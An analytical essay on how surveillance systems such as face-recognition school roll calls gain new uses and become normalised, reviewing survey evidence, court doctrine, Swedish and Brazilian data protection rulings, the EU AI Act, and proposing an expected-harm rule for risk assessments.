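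Security agencies, on the other hand, have stronger motives to extend their powers. They can point to a frightening event, and a tool that helps against one crime often helps against others. The Danish police began using their DNA database for burglary cases within months, while Paraná's department had not clearly put its roll-call software to a different use after several years. This difference may look larger than it is, because a new terrorism law is public, while a school that starts using attendance scans to discipline pupils might not announce it.

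The kind of data a system stores is probably a better guide to whether its uses will grow than the reason for introducing it. Paraná's roll call and Denmark's DNA register both created records of identified people that officials could search for other purposes. Parliament has extended the places and dates covered by the French Olympic software, but the software identifies nobody, so its recordings are not already sorted by name. An attendance system that stored only a headcount would save some of the same time and leave officials much less to reuse.

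## Do people get used to being watched?

People who live under surveillance usually adapt to it, but the evidence on whether they then accept more of it is mixed. American voters became a little more favourable to face recognition between 2019 and 2025, while support for police use of it in London fell in the year to June 2026. Americans' views on which police searches invade privacy seem fairly stable.

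### Privacy nicks

Uses can grow when officials permit them, whatever the public thinks. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan, in *Privacy Nicks*, describe another route, which runs through public attitudes. Their argument is a loop:

1. A small intrusion does too little immediate harm for the law to stop it.
2. People meet it often and get used to it.
3. Courts and lawmakers judge privacy partly by what people expect, so the legal threshold falls.
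4. A larger intrusion now passes, and people get used to that too.

They use "nicks" to mean uses of technology that make people's information more widely known or used, with little risk of immediate harm. Face recognition for shoppers in one Amazon grocery shop is an example. They call the serious cases "chops", such as stalking somebody with PimEyes, a website that searches for photographs of a face. Compared with a nick, a chop makes watching much easier, breaks more norms, gives the watcher more power, and reaches more people or hurts them more. These are differences of degree, so some systems are hard to classify. Paraná's roll call was unlikely to hurt a pupil on any given day, like a nick, but it reached more than 1,700 schools, like a chop.

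Hartzog and colleagues give three reasons why privacy law fails to address nicks. Courts look for harm, and a nick causes little. They often hold that people give up their claim by agreeing to a practice or exposing themselves to others. They also consider only the harm that follows closely from one act, so they don't count the combined harm of many acts. The argument is mostly about the United States. European authorities do sometimes stop a nick, as when Sweden's regulator fined a school board over one class's trial of face scans.

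The loop can continue even if people adapt only partly. Suppose intrusiveness runs from 0 to 100, people start at 0, and the law blocks any practice more than ten points above what they are used to. If people adapt fully to each new practice, the tenth can reach 100. If they adapt only halfway to each one, the nineteenth can reach 100. Intrusiveness stops rising if people don't adapt at all or if the legal limit is fixed.

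Attitudes to privacy have always changed, so a change in attitudes isn't enough to show that something is wrong. In *Normalizing Surveillance* (2021), Selinger and Rhee argue from research in moral psychology that widespread surveillance typically makes people favourably disposed towards it, which is a stronger claim than that people stop noticing it. They say that if this happens often, it can reduce people's autonomy and contribute to a slide towards less privacy and fewer civil liberties. On this view, the concern is how people come to approve of surveillance. One parent may read about a roll-call camera and decide that it is fine, while another approves because every school nearby has one. Only the first has judged the camera on its merits, but a poll would record both as approving.

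### Twelve people under constant surveillance

The Helsinki Privacy Experiment is one of the few studies that followed people as they adapted to being watched. Researchers put cameras and microphones in ten Finnish homes and logged what the residents did on their computers, phones and televisions. The 12 participants filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and 12 months, according to *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), an account from Aalto University. All but one participant felt annoyance, concern, anxiety or anger, though none reported anything as severe as depression. Computer logging bothered them as much as the cameras did.

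Their reactions levelled off after about three months. The Baltimore Times reports that ten of the 12 became accustomed to the surveillance. But almost all of them had also changed what they did at home. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others moved them out of the house. Antti Oulasvirta, one of the researchers, said these adjustments made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. One household left the study at six months, saying the loss of privacy had become unbearable.

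Some of the participants' calm may therefore have come from avoidance. Someone who makes private phone calls in the street has less to be upset about at home, but has not accepted the microphone. The sample also probably makes adapting look easier than it is. The participants had answered an internet advertisement, so the people who would have hated the cameras most are unlikely to have applied, and the later results don't include the unhappy household that left.

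French researchers saw less lasting resistance in four pairs of students, who each lived for a year in a flat with more than 70 sensors. The students began by protecting their data but eventually gave up, which the researchers attributed to habituation. One study had 12 participants and the other had eight, too few to show which pattern is typical. Both studies also looked at people adapting to one system, whereas normalisation requires that they become readier to accept others.

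### Repeated surveys point both ways

Surveys that ask the same question years apart are a better test of whether acceptance spreads. Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025) reports that support for the use of face recognition among registered voters rose from 42 per cent in June 2019 to 48 per cent in August 2025. Each survey covered about 2,000 voters, so chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about three points.

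Growing familiarity could explain this rise. Support grew faster in richer households, whose members probably fly more often and encounter more airport scanners. But the gap between Republicans and Democrats doubled, from six points to 12, although members of both parties presumably encounter the same cameras. Politics is a more likely reason for the wider gap, since a Republican administration was expanding the technology during the second survey.

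In London, support for live face recognition fell as the police used it more. The technology compares passers-by on police cameras with a list of wanted people. The mayor's office for policing and crime (MOPAC, 2026) runs a continuing survey of 19,200 Londoners. In the 12 months to June 2026, 77 per cent supported using the technology to identify violent criminals, down from 84 per cent a year earlier. Even if only a quarter of those surveyed had answered this question, chance alone would rarely produce a fall of more than about two points. In 2022–23, 80 per cent supported using it to identify serious criminals, a slightly different question.

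EC1 Echo, a local news site, reports that a trial at London's Tube stations began at Victoria in February 2026. Support for the cameras fell among the Londoners surveyed, when it should have risen if seeing the cameras made people favour them. But many of those surveyed may never have knowingly walked past one, so the fall is better evidence about the effect of news and debate than about the effect of seeing the cameras.

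Pew Research Center (2019) found that 30 per cent of US adults thought it acceptable for companies to use face recognition to track employees' attendance. Repeating the question would be a simple test of whether people have got used to the practice. In Britain, the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* acknowledges the need for research that can identify shifts in opinion. The government commissioned a survey for this purpose in January 2025, which could be the first in a series.

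Britain's data regulator, the ICO, reported that 73 per cent of people were comfortable with fingerprint recognition and 65 per cent with face recognition, and that comfort generally mirrored familiarity. People in its focus groups linked their comfort to unlocking phones and using online banking. Because the survey was done at one point in time, it cannot show whether familiarity made people comfortable or whether they chose to use what they were already comfortable with. Comfort with unlocking a phone is also a poor guide to how people feel about a camera that searches a crowd.

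### Do the courts' thresholds fall?

The third step of the loop should be easiest to see in American law. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the Fourth Amendment has protected expectations of privacy that society is prepared to recognise as reasonable. Critics call the test circular, because if a government watched everybody, soon nobody would expect privacy. The Supreme Court acknowledged this danger in *Smith v. Maryland* in 1979, writing that if the government announced on television that it would enter homes without warrants, people might stop expecting privacy there, and judges would then have to decide what people were entitled to expect.

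Two American law professors tested whether people's expectations of privacy follow the law. In June 2014 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *Riley v. California* that the police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The professors surveyed about 4,100 people in four separate samples, two weeks before the ruling, one week after it, and one and two years later. The average expectation of privacy in a phone, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 2.79 before the ruling to 3.00 just after it, then fell to 2.74 after one year and was 2.78 after two. The rise came entirely from the 40 per cent who said they had heard of the decision.

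This counts against the loop, because a clear and famous ruling moved opinion only slightly and briefly. But the ruling increased people's privacy, whereas the loop depends on people getting used to losing it. The same surveys also offer slight evidence for the loop. Over the two years, scores fell from 2.67 to 2.47 for face recognition at the Super Bowl and from 4.03 to 3.75 for remotely switching on a suspect's webcam. Expectations about GPS tracking, cameras in parks and fake phone masts did not change significantly.

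*Katz's Imperfect Circle* (Jacobi and Jaeger, 2024) also found no general fall in how intrusive people consider police methods, over a longer period. It asked 118 American adults to rate the intrusiveness of 20 methods from 0 to 100. Fifteen of the methods came from a survey published in 1993, and the old and new ratings correlated at 0.77. Twelve of the 15 scored higher than in the earlier survey. The rating for reading someone's bank records, for example, rose from 72 to 86, although American courts had allowed the practice throughout.

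The clear exception was questioning someone on a pavement for ten minutes, whose rating fell from 70 to 46. Police street stops had received enormous press attention, so the public may have got used to them. This fits the loop better than the other results, since street stops happen in public, unlike searches of bank records. However, the sample was only 118 online participants, who may differ from the people surveyed in 1993 in ways that affect their ratings.

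Stable public attitudes protect privacy only if judges consult them. Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) examined how lawyers present research on privacy to courts and found that few courts had embraced such research. Jacobi and Jaeger (2025) conclude that judges are likely to mistake their own expectations for society's. If so, the legal threshold could fall because judges get used to a technology, even if most other people don't.

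Judges may also let a technology spread while they wait for social norms to settle. *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law* cites a 2010 case about government employees' text messages, in which the Supreme Court declined to say much about new technology until its role in society was clearer. The article argues that, in the meantime, the government can use the technology freely, and the companies that sell it shape the norms that judges will later consult. In this version of the third step, widespread use is enough, even if public opinion doesn't change.

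### Does one use prepare people for the next?

The last step of the loop, from a small intrusion to a larger one, has the least direct evidence. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, argues that monitoring during the COVID-19 pandemic put the public at risk of accepting, or even favouring, government surveillance unrelated to health. He relies on earlier psychological studies rather than measurements of attitudes before and after the pandemic. The American surveys from 2019 and 2025 fit his prediction, but so much else changed between them that they cannot confirm it.

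An experiment by Jacobi and Jaeger suggests one way acceptance could spread. They described eight cases in which police obtained information stored by a new technology. For each, they told participants that 23, 51, 74 or 89 per cent of people believed there was a reasonable expectation of privacy. Participants who heard that a majority believed this reported a stronger expectation of privacy themselves than those who heard 23 per cent. Whether the majority was 51 or 89 per cent made no significant difference. If opinion works the same way outside the experiment, acceptance of a system could rise quickly once people think most others accept it.

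Experiments like this probably exaggerate lasting change. At the end of the *Riley* surveys, the professors told participants about the ruling and asked about phone searches again. Among those who had not heard of it, the score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, an increase four times as large as the one the ruling had produced nationwide. People tend to repeat information that a researcher has just given them, and the ruling's nationwide effect had disappeared within a year.

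A better test would randomly assign some people to use a small system for several months, such as a face scan at a library door, and then ask everyone about a larger one, such as cameras that track attendance at lectures. If those who had used the face scan accepted the cameras more readily than the others, that would be direct evidence that using a small system makes people more willing to accept a larger one.

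### Four reasons for not complaining

Someone who no longer complains about a camera may be in any of four states, which a survey can easily confuse.

| State | What the person thinks or does | Likely reaction if refusing became easy |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Thinks the system is worth having | Keep using it |
| Indifference | Rarely thinks about it | Do nothing |
| Resignation | Dislikes it but sees no way out | Refuse |
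| Changed behaviour | Acts differently to avoid it | Refuse, then return to old habits |

People can approve of being watched and still worry about it. In a 2026 poll reported by EC1 Echo, 70 per cent of Londoners supported police use of face recognition. But 72 per cent wanted the public to have a say in how it is used, and two-thirds worried that errors could get people into trouble unfairly. Some supporters might change their minds if the police handled an error badly.

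Resignation is easy to mistake for indifference. The communication scholars Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for when people want control over their information but feel unable to get it. Harvard Magazine describes both states, reporting that most people are numb to everyday threats to their privacy and that they have no real choice about them. The difference matters for policy because resigned people would immediately use an easy way to refuse, but it would do little for people who don't care.

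Behaviour can also change without any protest. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the agency's mass surveillance of Americans. Jon Penney, a legal scholar, studied Wikipedia articles on subjects such as al-Qaeda, dirty bombs and jihad. According to Harvard Magazine, he found a sudden decline in readers' searches for these terms that was still continuing when his study ended more than a year later. Hardly anybody had been punished for reading such articles, so he thought fear of prosecution could not fully explain the decline and self-censorship was more likely.

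If readers had got used to surveillance, their searches should have recovered. The continuing decline suggests that people may keep avoiding surveillance long after the news about it fades. But interest in al-Qaeda may have been falling for other reasons, which would produce the same slow decline. The sudden drop in June 2013 is stronger evidence that surveillance affected searches, because a gradual loss of interest would not explain it.

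### Learning that it is harmless

People may also get used to surveillance because they learn that it does no harm. Security cameras once seemed extremely invasive and now seem ordinary. Hartzog and colleagues treat this as a loss, but someone who feared the cameras and then saw 20 years pass without trouble may have had good reason to relax. Experience can also lead people to reject a system, as when teachers in Paraná tried the face scan and went back to calling the roll.

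People learn little about rare harms from personal experience, however. Suppose a parent thinks it equally likely that a face database is harmless or that it harms one pupil in 100 each year, through a leak or a wrong match. If it is harmful, a child still has a 95 per cent chance of getting through five years unharmed (0.99^5). Five years without harm should therefore raise the parent's confidence that the database is harmless only from 50 to 51 per cent. If that confidence rises to 80 per cent, something other than the child's experience has caused it.

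Parents can learn much more from a whole school's experience. Five years with 200 pupils is 1,000 pupil-years, and a harmful system would have less than one chance in 20,000 of leaving every pupil unharmed over that time. But parents can conclude that the system isn't harmful only if they would hear about any harm. If a school shares face templates with the police without telling families, or a pupil never finds out why an official stopped her, the lack of reports isn't evidence that the system is safe.

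Several kinds of evidence could distinguish learning from mere exposure:

- What people learn about one system should not carry over to a system with different risks. If living with a door scanner makes residents equally happy about cameras that read emotions, they have probably not learned much about either.
- People who approve because a system has a good record should change their minds when they hear of a leak or misuse. If their approval does not depend on the record, bad news should affect them less.
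- People who have learned that a system is safe should stay with it when they can easily leave, whereas resigned people should leave.

A university could test the first two explanations together. It could put face scanners in 20 of its 40 residences, chosen at random, and after a year show half the residents of every building the scanners' record of errors, leaks and police requests. If approval rose only among students who saw a good record, whether or not their building had a scanner, they would be learning from the record. If approval rose among everyone whose building had a scanner, including those who saw a bad record, and they also became more accepting of cameras in lecture halls, exposure would be the better explanation.

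## How does the law weigh a small benefit?

American judges ask what privacy people expect, so changing habits can affect what the law protects. Data protection authorities in the European Union and Brazil first ask what the institution needs. In two rulings on school roll calls, they decided that saving teachers time did not justify scanning children's faces. The same laws leave more room for policing and safety, so convenience is probably a weaker legal argument for an invasive system there than either of those.

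### Four rules

The EU's GDPR and Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, share four rules that apply to these systems:

- **Necessity:** an institution may not use an intrusive method if a less intrusive one would achieve its aim.
- **Proportionality:** the benefit must be worth the intrusion.
- **Purpose limitation:** an institution may not reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected them for.
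- **Impact assessment:** before starting anything high-risk, an institution should analyse the risks to people in writing.

Both laws also class biometric data as sensitive, which means that an institution needs a specific exception to use them at all.

The necessity test differs from an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a school spends 1,000 hours a year calling the roll, and cards would save 800 hours and cameras 900. An economist would weigh the extra 100 hours saved by the camera against its extra intrusion, while a regulator would ask whether the school can achieve its aim satisfactorily without the camera. If the aim is to know who is present, a paper register achieves it, so the camera fails the test even though it saves 900 hours. But if the aim is to record attendance as quickly as possible, only the camera achieves it.

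The result therefore depends heavily on how the regulator describes the aim. If an institution could include speed in its aim, it would nearly always pass. The European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, rejected that argument for face recognition in 2019, saying that efficiency and convenience were not enough.

### Skellefteå: consent and routine work

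The school board in Skellefteå had asked parents for explicit consent to its three-week trial, and teachers took attendance in the usual way for pupils who declined. Datainspektionen still held that the consent was invalid, because pupils depend on their school for grades, student finance and their chances of a job or further study, and so cannot refuse freely. The authority accepted that consent can work for something like photographs for a school directory, but attendance is a compulsory check and the result matters to the pupil.

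The board also relied on its legal duties to handle cases efficiently, act on absence and report truancy to the student finance agency. Datainspektionen agreed that schools have a legal ground for taking attendance. But Swedish law requires a more precise legal basis for more intrusive measures, and no statute expressly allowed schools to use biometric data to record attendance.

One exception lets Swedish public bodies use sensitive data for an important public interest, but lawmakers did not intend it for routine use in everyday work. Datainspektionen held that taking attendance was a routine task of this kind. This reasoning makes small efficiency gains especially hard to justify, because the more often a school performs a task, the more time automation could save and the less likely the task is to qualify for the exception.

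The authority found the cameras disproportionate because the board could have checked attendance less intrusively. It considered the intrusion large even though the trial was short and involved only 22 pupils, and it noted that the GDPR has no exemption for pilot projects.

The ruling's reasoning on the board's reliability argument is weak. Datainspektionen did not say which alternative it preferred or compare how often each one failed, and a less intrusive method that fails often is a poor alternative. But the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the institution, and the board had tested tags and an app, so it was well placed to supply the failure rates.

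The board had also written a risk assessment, which concluded that the pupils' sensitive data needed no special analysis. The computer was offline, only authorised staff could use it, parents had agreed, and the school would delete the data after the trial. Most of these are precautions against a leak. Datainspektionen found that the assessment did not analyse the risks to pupils' rights or whether the scans were proportionate. The regulator also held that the board should have consulted it before starting the trial.

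Datainspektionen, the authority now called IMY, fined the board 200,000 kronor, or about €20,000, according to its *Facial recognition in school renders Sweden's first GDPR fine* (2019). The authority treated the board's motive as an aggravating factor: the board had scanned faces to make its work more efficient, so it had acted intentionally. The short trial and small class counted in the board's favour.

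IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, considered the fine high for a publicly funded body, since it was 2 per cent of the maximum for Swedish authorities. It comes to about 9,000 kronor per pupil, but less than 12 kronor for each of the 17,280 hours the board expected to save in a year. If the board believed its own estimate, the fine alone was a weak deterrent. The authority also formally warned that further scanning would probably break the law, which mattered more because a second fine could have been much larger.

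### Paraná: a fallback that undermined the case

In Brazil, an organisation can use sensitive data without consent only if doing so is indispensable for one of the purposes listed in the law. Paraná's education department gave three legal grounds for its roll call: meeting a legal obligation, carrying out public policy and protecting children. ANPD rejected all three in its Technical Note 4/2026.

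- **Legal obligation:** schools have to record attendance, but no law requires them to do so with faces. The department's resolution of May 2023 created a duty for pupils to enrol, which is not the same as a duty on the department.
- **Public policy:** this ground requires a law or regulation, and ANPD held that a resolution signed by the state's education secretary ranks too low. Otherwise an official could write the rule and also be the one who benefits from it.
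- **Protecting children:** the article that the department cited adds conditions for using children's data and does not authorise any use by itself.

The department had also asked parents to sign a consent form, although none of its three grounds requires consent. ANPD considered this misleading because a parent could reasonably conclude that the scan depended on their permission.

The resolution itself allowed a manual register when the network failed. ANPD inferred that a manual register can do the job, which weakened the claim that face scans were indispensable.

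A manual register produces the same list of names as the scans, so the department would have had a weak case if it had argued that having a fallback does not make the main system unnecessary. That argument works better for a hospital, which still needs mains electricity because its generator is a poor substitute. A better objection is that ANPD's reasoning could discourage fallbacks. A school that refused to let anybody in without a scan would treat pupils more harshly, yet its system might look more necessary because it had no fallback. ANPD avoided rewarding such a school by also asking whether the scans were proportionate.

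They were not, according to ANPD, partly because the department had never shown that they saved time. The department told ANPD that the saving could vary by 100 per cent depending on how familiar a teacher was with the technology, and it produced no study done after the system was introduced. It also claimed that the system saved the cost of printed registers, but the department had already replaced those with an online register. ANPD suggested that the online register, or magnetic cards, could provide the same saving with less risk. When ANPD asked about less intrusive methods, the department answered that face recognition was highly efficient.

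ANPD also pointed out that, with any automated roll call, teachers repeat some of the work if they check the software's matches, and errors remain in the record if they don't.

The benefit shrinks over time as children's faces change. The department kept biometric data for as long as a pupil was enrolled in the state's schools, which ANPD calculated could mean 14 years, the length of compulsory education in Brazil. It cited a study that followed children for eight years and compared new photographs with the original ones, using a threshold that let through one false match in 1,000 comparisons.

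| Years since the first photograph | Correct matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.52% | 1.48% |
| 4 | 95.68% | 4.32% |
| 6 | 87.24% | 12.76% |
| 8 | 71.32% | 28.68% |

In a class of 35, the rate after two years would mean about one missed pupil every two lessons, and the rate after eight years would mean ten every lesson. A school can avoid this by photographing pupils again, but doing so every two years across the state would take about 17,000 staff hours a year at two minutes a pupil, and the department would have to subtract those hours from any saving.

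To strengthen its case, the department repeated its claim that the system also made schools safer. ANPD replied that this was a completely different purpose from the one the department had given parents. By making this argument, the department had in effect admitted to a second breach, this one of purpose limitation.

The latest version of the impact assessment was dated 25 January 2021, almost six months before the pilot began and more than two years before the scans became compulsory. It dealt mainly with leaks and unauthorised access. ANPD found nothing in it about constant monitoring of children, use of the system for new purposes, links to police databases or pupils getting used to biometric surveillance. The department also argued that it converted faces into codes that nobody could turn back into pictures. ANPD answered that even if this were true, someone could still use a code to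 recognise a pupil.

### Does the suspension still stand?

ANPD's *Despacho Decisório nº 2/2026/SFI* (2026), signed on 4 August and published two days later, ordered the department to immediately stop photographing, comparing and sharing pupils' faces for attendance, including through contractors. The state may not resume until ANPD decides otherwise. The department had ten working days to appeal and to prove that it had stopped, including the date and time it switched off the software.

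The suspension still appears to be in force. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reported on 3 December that ANPD had opened proceedings that could lead to penalties and mentioned no decision to lift the order. The state has until 15 December to present its defence. The order is a precaution, not a punishment, but ANPD warned that disobeying it would count against the state in any later case.

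A separate lawsuit is under way. State prosecutors sued in April 2025, seeking an end to the scans and 15 million reais in compensation, according to Privacy International's *Prosecution asks the government of Paraná to be condemned for facial recognition*. Queiroz puts the contract between Celepar and Valid at 12.1 million reais, including extensions, though the state may not have paid all of it.

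Other Brazilian schools may now find the same argument harder to make. Ramiro expects ANPD's decision to have effects nationwide, and quotes non-binding guidance from the education ministry that advises against face recognition in schools and recommends manual or ordinary digital registers. But ANPD did not declare all such systems illegal, so a state could try again with a proper law, a measured saving and a better impact assessment.

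### Safety gets a better hearing

The Swedish authority that stopped the school's cameras has also approved police use of face recognition to identify criminal suspects. According to Digital Watch's *Swedish DPA allows the police to use facial recognition technology*, the authority accepted the police's impact assessment and safeguards, though the police still had to set a time limit for keeping the data. A separate EU law covers police work and allows the use of biometric data only where strictly necessary. The police may have no other good way to identify an unknown suspect from a photograph, whereas a teacher can see who is in the room by looking.

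A security purpose does not guarantee approval. In 2021 IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, found that the country's police had unlawfully used Clearview AI, an app that searches a huge collection of faces. According to IMY's *Swedish DPA*, it ordered the police to inform the people whose data they had disclosed, where secrecy rules allowed, and to try to have the data erased.

A similar limit arose in Brazil's football stadiums. ANPD (2025) examined Estádio Seguro ("safe stadium"), a government project to find people wanted by the authorities and combat crime at matches. Clubs could also cite a national sports law. But ANPD's preliminary view was that clubs did not need to make children under 16 enroll their faces to enter, because clubs could protect them in less intrusive ways.

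Safety still has two advantages over convenience. First, regulators usually accept safety as an important aim, and it is harder to prove that a less intrusive method would prevent the same attacks. Second, processing sensitive data often requires a statute. A government can ask parliament for one after a terrorist attack or before the Olympics, as France did, but it would struggle to get a law passed to save teachers four minutes a lesson.

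These advantages give institutions a reason to describe a convenience system as a safety system. Paraná's attempt failed because the department cited safety only after presenting the system to parents as a register. A department that cited safety from the start would avoid that breach, though it would still have to show that the cameras improved safety. If institutions learn from these rulings, counts of stated reasons could show convenience declining in Europe and Brazil even if their motives stay the same.

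### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies in addition to the GDPR. It classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, and its rules are stricter for schools and workplaces than for most other uses.

| Use | Treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Detecting prohibited behaviour in exams | High-risk |
| Monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour | High-risk |
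| Identifying people at a distance without their active involvement | High-risk, and largely banned for live police use in public places |
| Confirming that one person is who they claim to be | Outside the high-risk category for biometrics |
| A system used only for national security, defence or military purposes | Outside the Act |

The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025, ahead of the duties for high-risk systems. It would cover software that judged from pupils' faces whether they were bored, as Celepar's programme in Paraná proposed. Software that only measures whether pupils are facing the board is a harder case, because it need not infer an emotion. The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as tiredness, so it does not ban an alarm for drowsy lorry drivers.

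The safety exception could become a loophole. An employer could not lawfully buy a camera to find out which staff were frustrated, but a supplier might offer the same camera as a way to prevent accidents caused by stress. Whether this worked would depend on how strictly regulators read "safety". They could require evidence that the camera prevents accidents and forbid the employer to view the results for any other purpose.

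High-risk systems are legal, but suppliers have to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Employers have to tell workers about these systems. A public university that buys exam monitoring software has to assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. None of these duties requires the university to show that an exam hall would be impractical, which is still a question under the GDPR.

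The Act is in one respect more lenient than the GDPR towards small conveniences. A system on the high-risk list can be exempted from that category if it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents, and poses no significant risk. The supplier makes this judgement first and must document it. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates aspects such as their performance, reliability or behaviour. Software that scores employees therefore cannot qualify, even if it saves only a little time.

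A face-scan register is harder to classify. Attendance is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses in education. The system identifies many people at once from a photograph, which suggests high-risk biometric identification, but pupils who pose for the teacher may count as actively involved, which would take the system out of that category. A supplier could therefore argue that it has few obligations under the Act. The school would still have to explain under the GDPR why it needed to scan faces, so the Swedish ruling would be the bigger obstacle.

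The AI Act's widest exception is for national security. A school that buys exam software has to comply with the Act, but a spy agency that uses AI to search for faces does not, provided it uses the system only for national security. Other laws may still limit the agency, but the Act does not cover some of the most intrusive surveillance.

### Where a signature is enough

The Illinois law that White Castle broke is one of the strictest biometric laws in the United States, but unlike the GDPR, it does not require a company to show that a card would be inadequate. White Castle's use of finger scans for pay stubs would have been lawful with the right consent form.

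In Britain, whose law derives from the GDPR, a consent form would not have let Serco keep its scanners, because the regulator objected that cards could do the job. The Illinois law also covers only private companies, so it does not apply to public schools there.

Consent rules offer little protection to people who can't easily refuse, whereas the necessity test requires the institution to justify the system even if nobody complains. But consent lets people choose a convenience that a regulator might consider pointless. Some residents at the University of Kentucky may prefer a face scan to a card, and if cards still work, it is hard to see why the law should stop them.

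India's Supreme Court wanted the authorities to consider an option to refuse the lifelong numbers given to pupils. That option would improve consent, but it would not test whether schools need the numbers. Telangana's education department could tie face-scan attendance to exam eligibility with a memo. Under the GDPR, its officials would have had to find a legal basis for the scans and justify the new purpose, and a regulator could have challenged both.

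American public institutions face some limits. The judge in Cleveland found a room scan unreasonable partly because the university could not show that the scan worked, which is close to asking for proportionality. But that rule comes from the Constitution and binds only public bodies. New York went further and banned face recognition in schools outright, so regulators don't have to judge each school's case, but schools also have no way to prove theirs. In many other places, the main limits on using invasive AI for a small convenience are its price and the risk of bad publicity.

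### What the tests leave out

Data protection law deals with one institution at a time. A GDPR impact assessment must include the risks to the people whose data the institution uses. If a school's camera makes a neighbouring school more likely to buy one, the neighbouring school's pupils are not among those people. The Paraná department had cited exam monitoring to defend measuring attention in class, but no university assessing its exam software would have had to consider schoolchildren in Paraná.

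The tests also handle accumulation badly. In one day, a pupil might have their face scanned at the gate, in the lunch queue, for the register and in an exam, by systems that different bodies run. A regulator who receives a complaint about the register will judge only the register. Each of what Hartzog and colleagues call "nicks" can therefore pass the tests, particularly in countries where safety or consent gives it a lawful basis. Regulators can consider links between databases, as ANPD did, but nobody has to add up how much of a person's day such systems cover.

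Splitting a system into parts can help with the opposite problem, when a useful tool brings unnecessary surveillance. In the Amazon case, France's highest administrative court could accept the measures of workers' activity and still reject the month of stored data. A regulator who treated the warehouse scanner as a single product would have had to accept the unnecessary data or lose the useful part.

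Future uses are the hardest to cover, because a parent who relies on the current purpose is relying partly on future politicians. Purpose limitation can stop officials from reusing data on their own initiative, but a parliament can pass a new law that allows the reuse. Denmark passed such a law to let its police register burglars' DNA. The GDPR allows a national law to authorise an otherwise incompatible use if it is necessary and proportionate for aims such as public security.

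A company that holds personal data can also change owners. The state of Paraná is now privatising Celepar, which holds records for the state's schools. Queiroz asks how the government will supervise Celepar afterwards, when it could not show ANPD that it controlled pupils' data even while it owned the company. An assessment dated January 2021 could have considered a change of ownership, but the law does not require anyone to estimate how likely one is.

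ANPD came closest to filling these gaps when it criticised the department for ignoring normalisation, wider purposes and links with security databases. It treated them as risks that a proper assessment should include, but did not suggest how to measure them or how to weigh them against a benefit that an institution has demonstrated.

Even a good test works only if somebody applies it in time. Datainspektionen learned of the Skellefteå trial from the media, and ANPD opened its case after a complaint. The Swedish decision came within a year of the three-week trial. In Paraná, the suspension came five years after the pilot and more than three years after the scans became compulsory. A pupil who began the three-year upper-secondary course in early 2023 could have finished it before the regulator intervened.

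## How should a risk assessment count later uses and changed expectations?

An assessor can count a possible later use by estimating how much adopting the system raises the chance of that use, multiplying the increase by the harm the use would cause, and comparing the result with the saving. When the saving is small, a rise of one or two percentage points in the chance of a serious harm can outweigh it. The assessor also has to count effects on other institutions, which existing legal tests mostly ignore.

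### A simple rule

An institution should adopt a system only if:

b × T > Δp × H + S

- b is the yearly gain over the best less intrusive alternative.
- T is the number of years of use.
- Δp ("delta p") is the rise in the chance of a harmful later use that adopting the system causes.
- H is the harm of that later use if it happens.
- S is the harm that adopting does through other institutions, for example by making them more likely to link their records.

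The gain, b, is the system's benefit minus its price, the time staff spend correcting it, and any harm it does in its intended use, such as marking a girl absent from a lesson she attended. In Cascavel, some teachers needed about five minutes to scan a class, which is how long the state said a manual roll call took. For them b is zero or less, and they could reject the camera without estimating anything else.

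H should also be net of benefits. A face database that the police can search may help them find a missing child, and that benefit reduces H. If the assessor identifies several harmful later uses, each needs its own Δp and H.

Δp is the chance of a later use if the system is adopted minus the chance if it isn't. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the police will search pupils' faces within ten years if the school starts scanning. If it doesn't, the chance is 9 per cent, because the school already has enrolment photographs that software could turn into face templates. Δp is then one percentage point, and an assessor who used the full 10 per cent would overstate the expected harm of scanning tenfold.

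Δp is zero only if the police would get the faces just as soon, and for as many pupils, without the school's help. Setting it at zero simply because the police would get the faces anyway is the opposite mistake.

Nobody knows what share of systems gain new uses, and that figure alone would not be enough to calculate Δp. If 30 per cent of adopting institutions ended up with a harmful use, researchers would still need to know what share of similar institutions ended up with one without the system. If that share were 25 per cent, adoption would account for only five of the 30 percentage points.

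### A school of 1,000 pupils

Suppose a face-scan register saves a school 200 hours of staff time a year compared with the best camera-free register. At €40 an hour, the gain is €8,000 a year, or €40,000 over five years. Suppose the harmful later use would cost each of the 1,000 pupils €2,000 on average, so H is €2 million. Leaving S out for now, the school breaks even when Δp is 2 percentage points, because 2 per cent of €2 million is €40,000. If adopting the register raises the chance of harm by more than 2 percentage points, the school should refuse it.

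An average of €2,000 could mean that one pupil in ten suffers a harm worth €20,000, such as losing a year of study after a wrong match. If the average is €200, H is €200,000 and the break-even Δp is 20 per cent. Two governors could therefore agree about the time saved and the chance of misuse but vote differently because they disagree about how bad the misuse would be.

How long the school keeps the data can matter as much as how long it uses the system. Suppose each year of holding the templates adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of harm. If the school deletes them after five years, when it stops using the system, Δp is about 1 per cent and the expected harm is €20,000, half the gain. If it keeps them for 14 years, as ANPD calculated that Paraná could, Δp is about 2.8 per cent and the expected harm is about €55,000, more than the gain.

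Changed expectations can distort H. Suppose the school reviews the system after five years and asks parents how much they would pay to prevent the later use. By then the parents are used to the cameras, and their average answer has fallen from €2,000 to €200. The break-even Δp rises from 2 to 20 per cent, so a system the school should have refused may now pass easily, although a leak or a wrong match would do as much damage as before.

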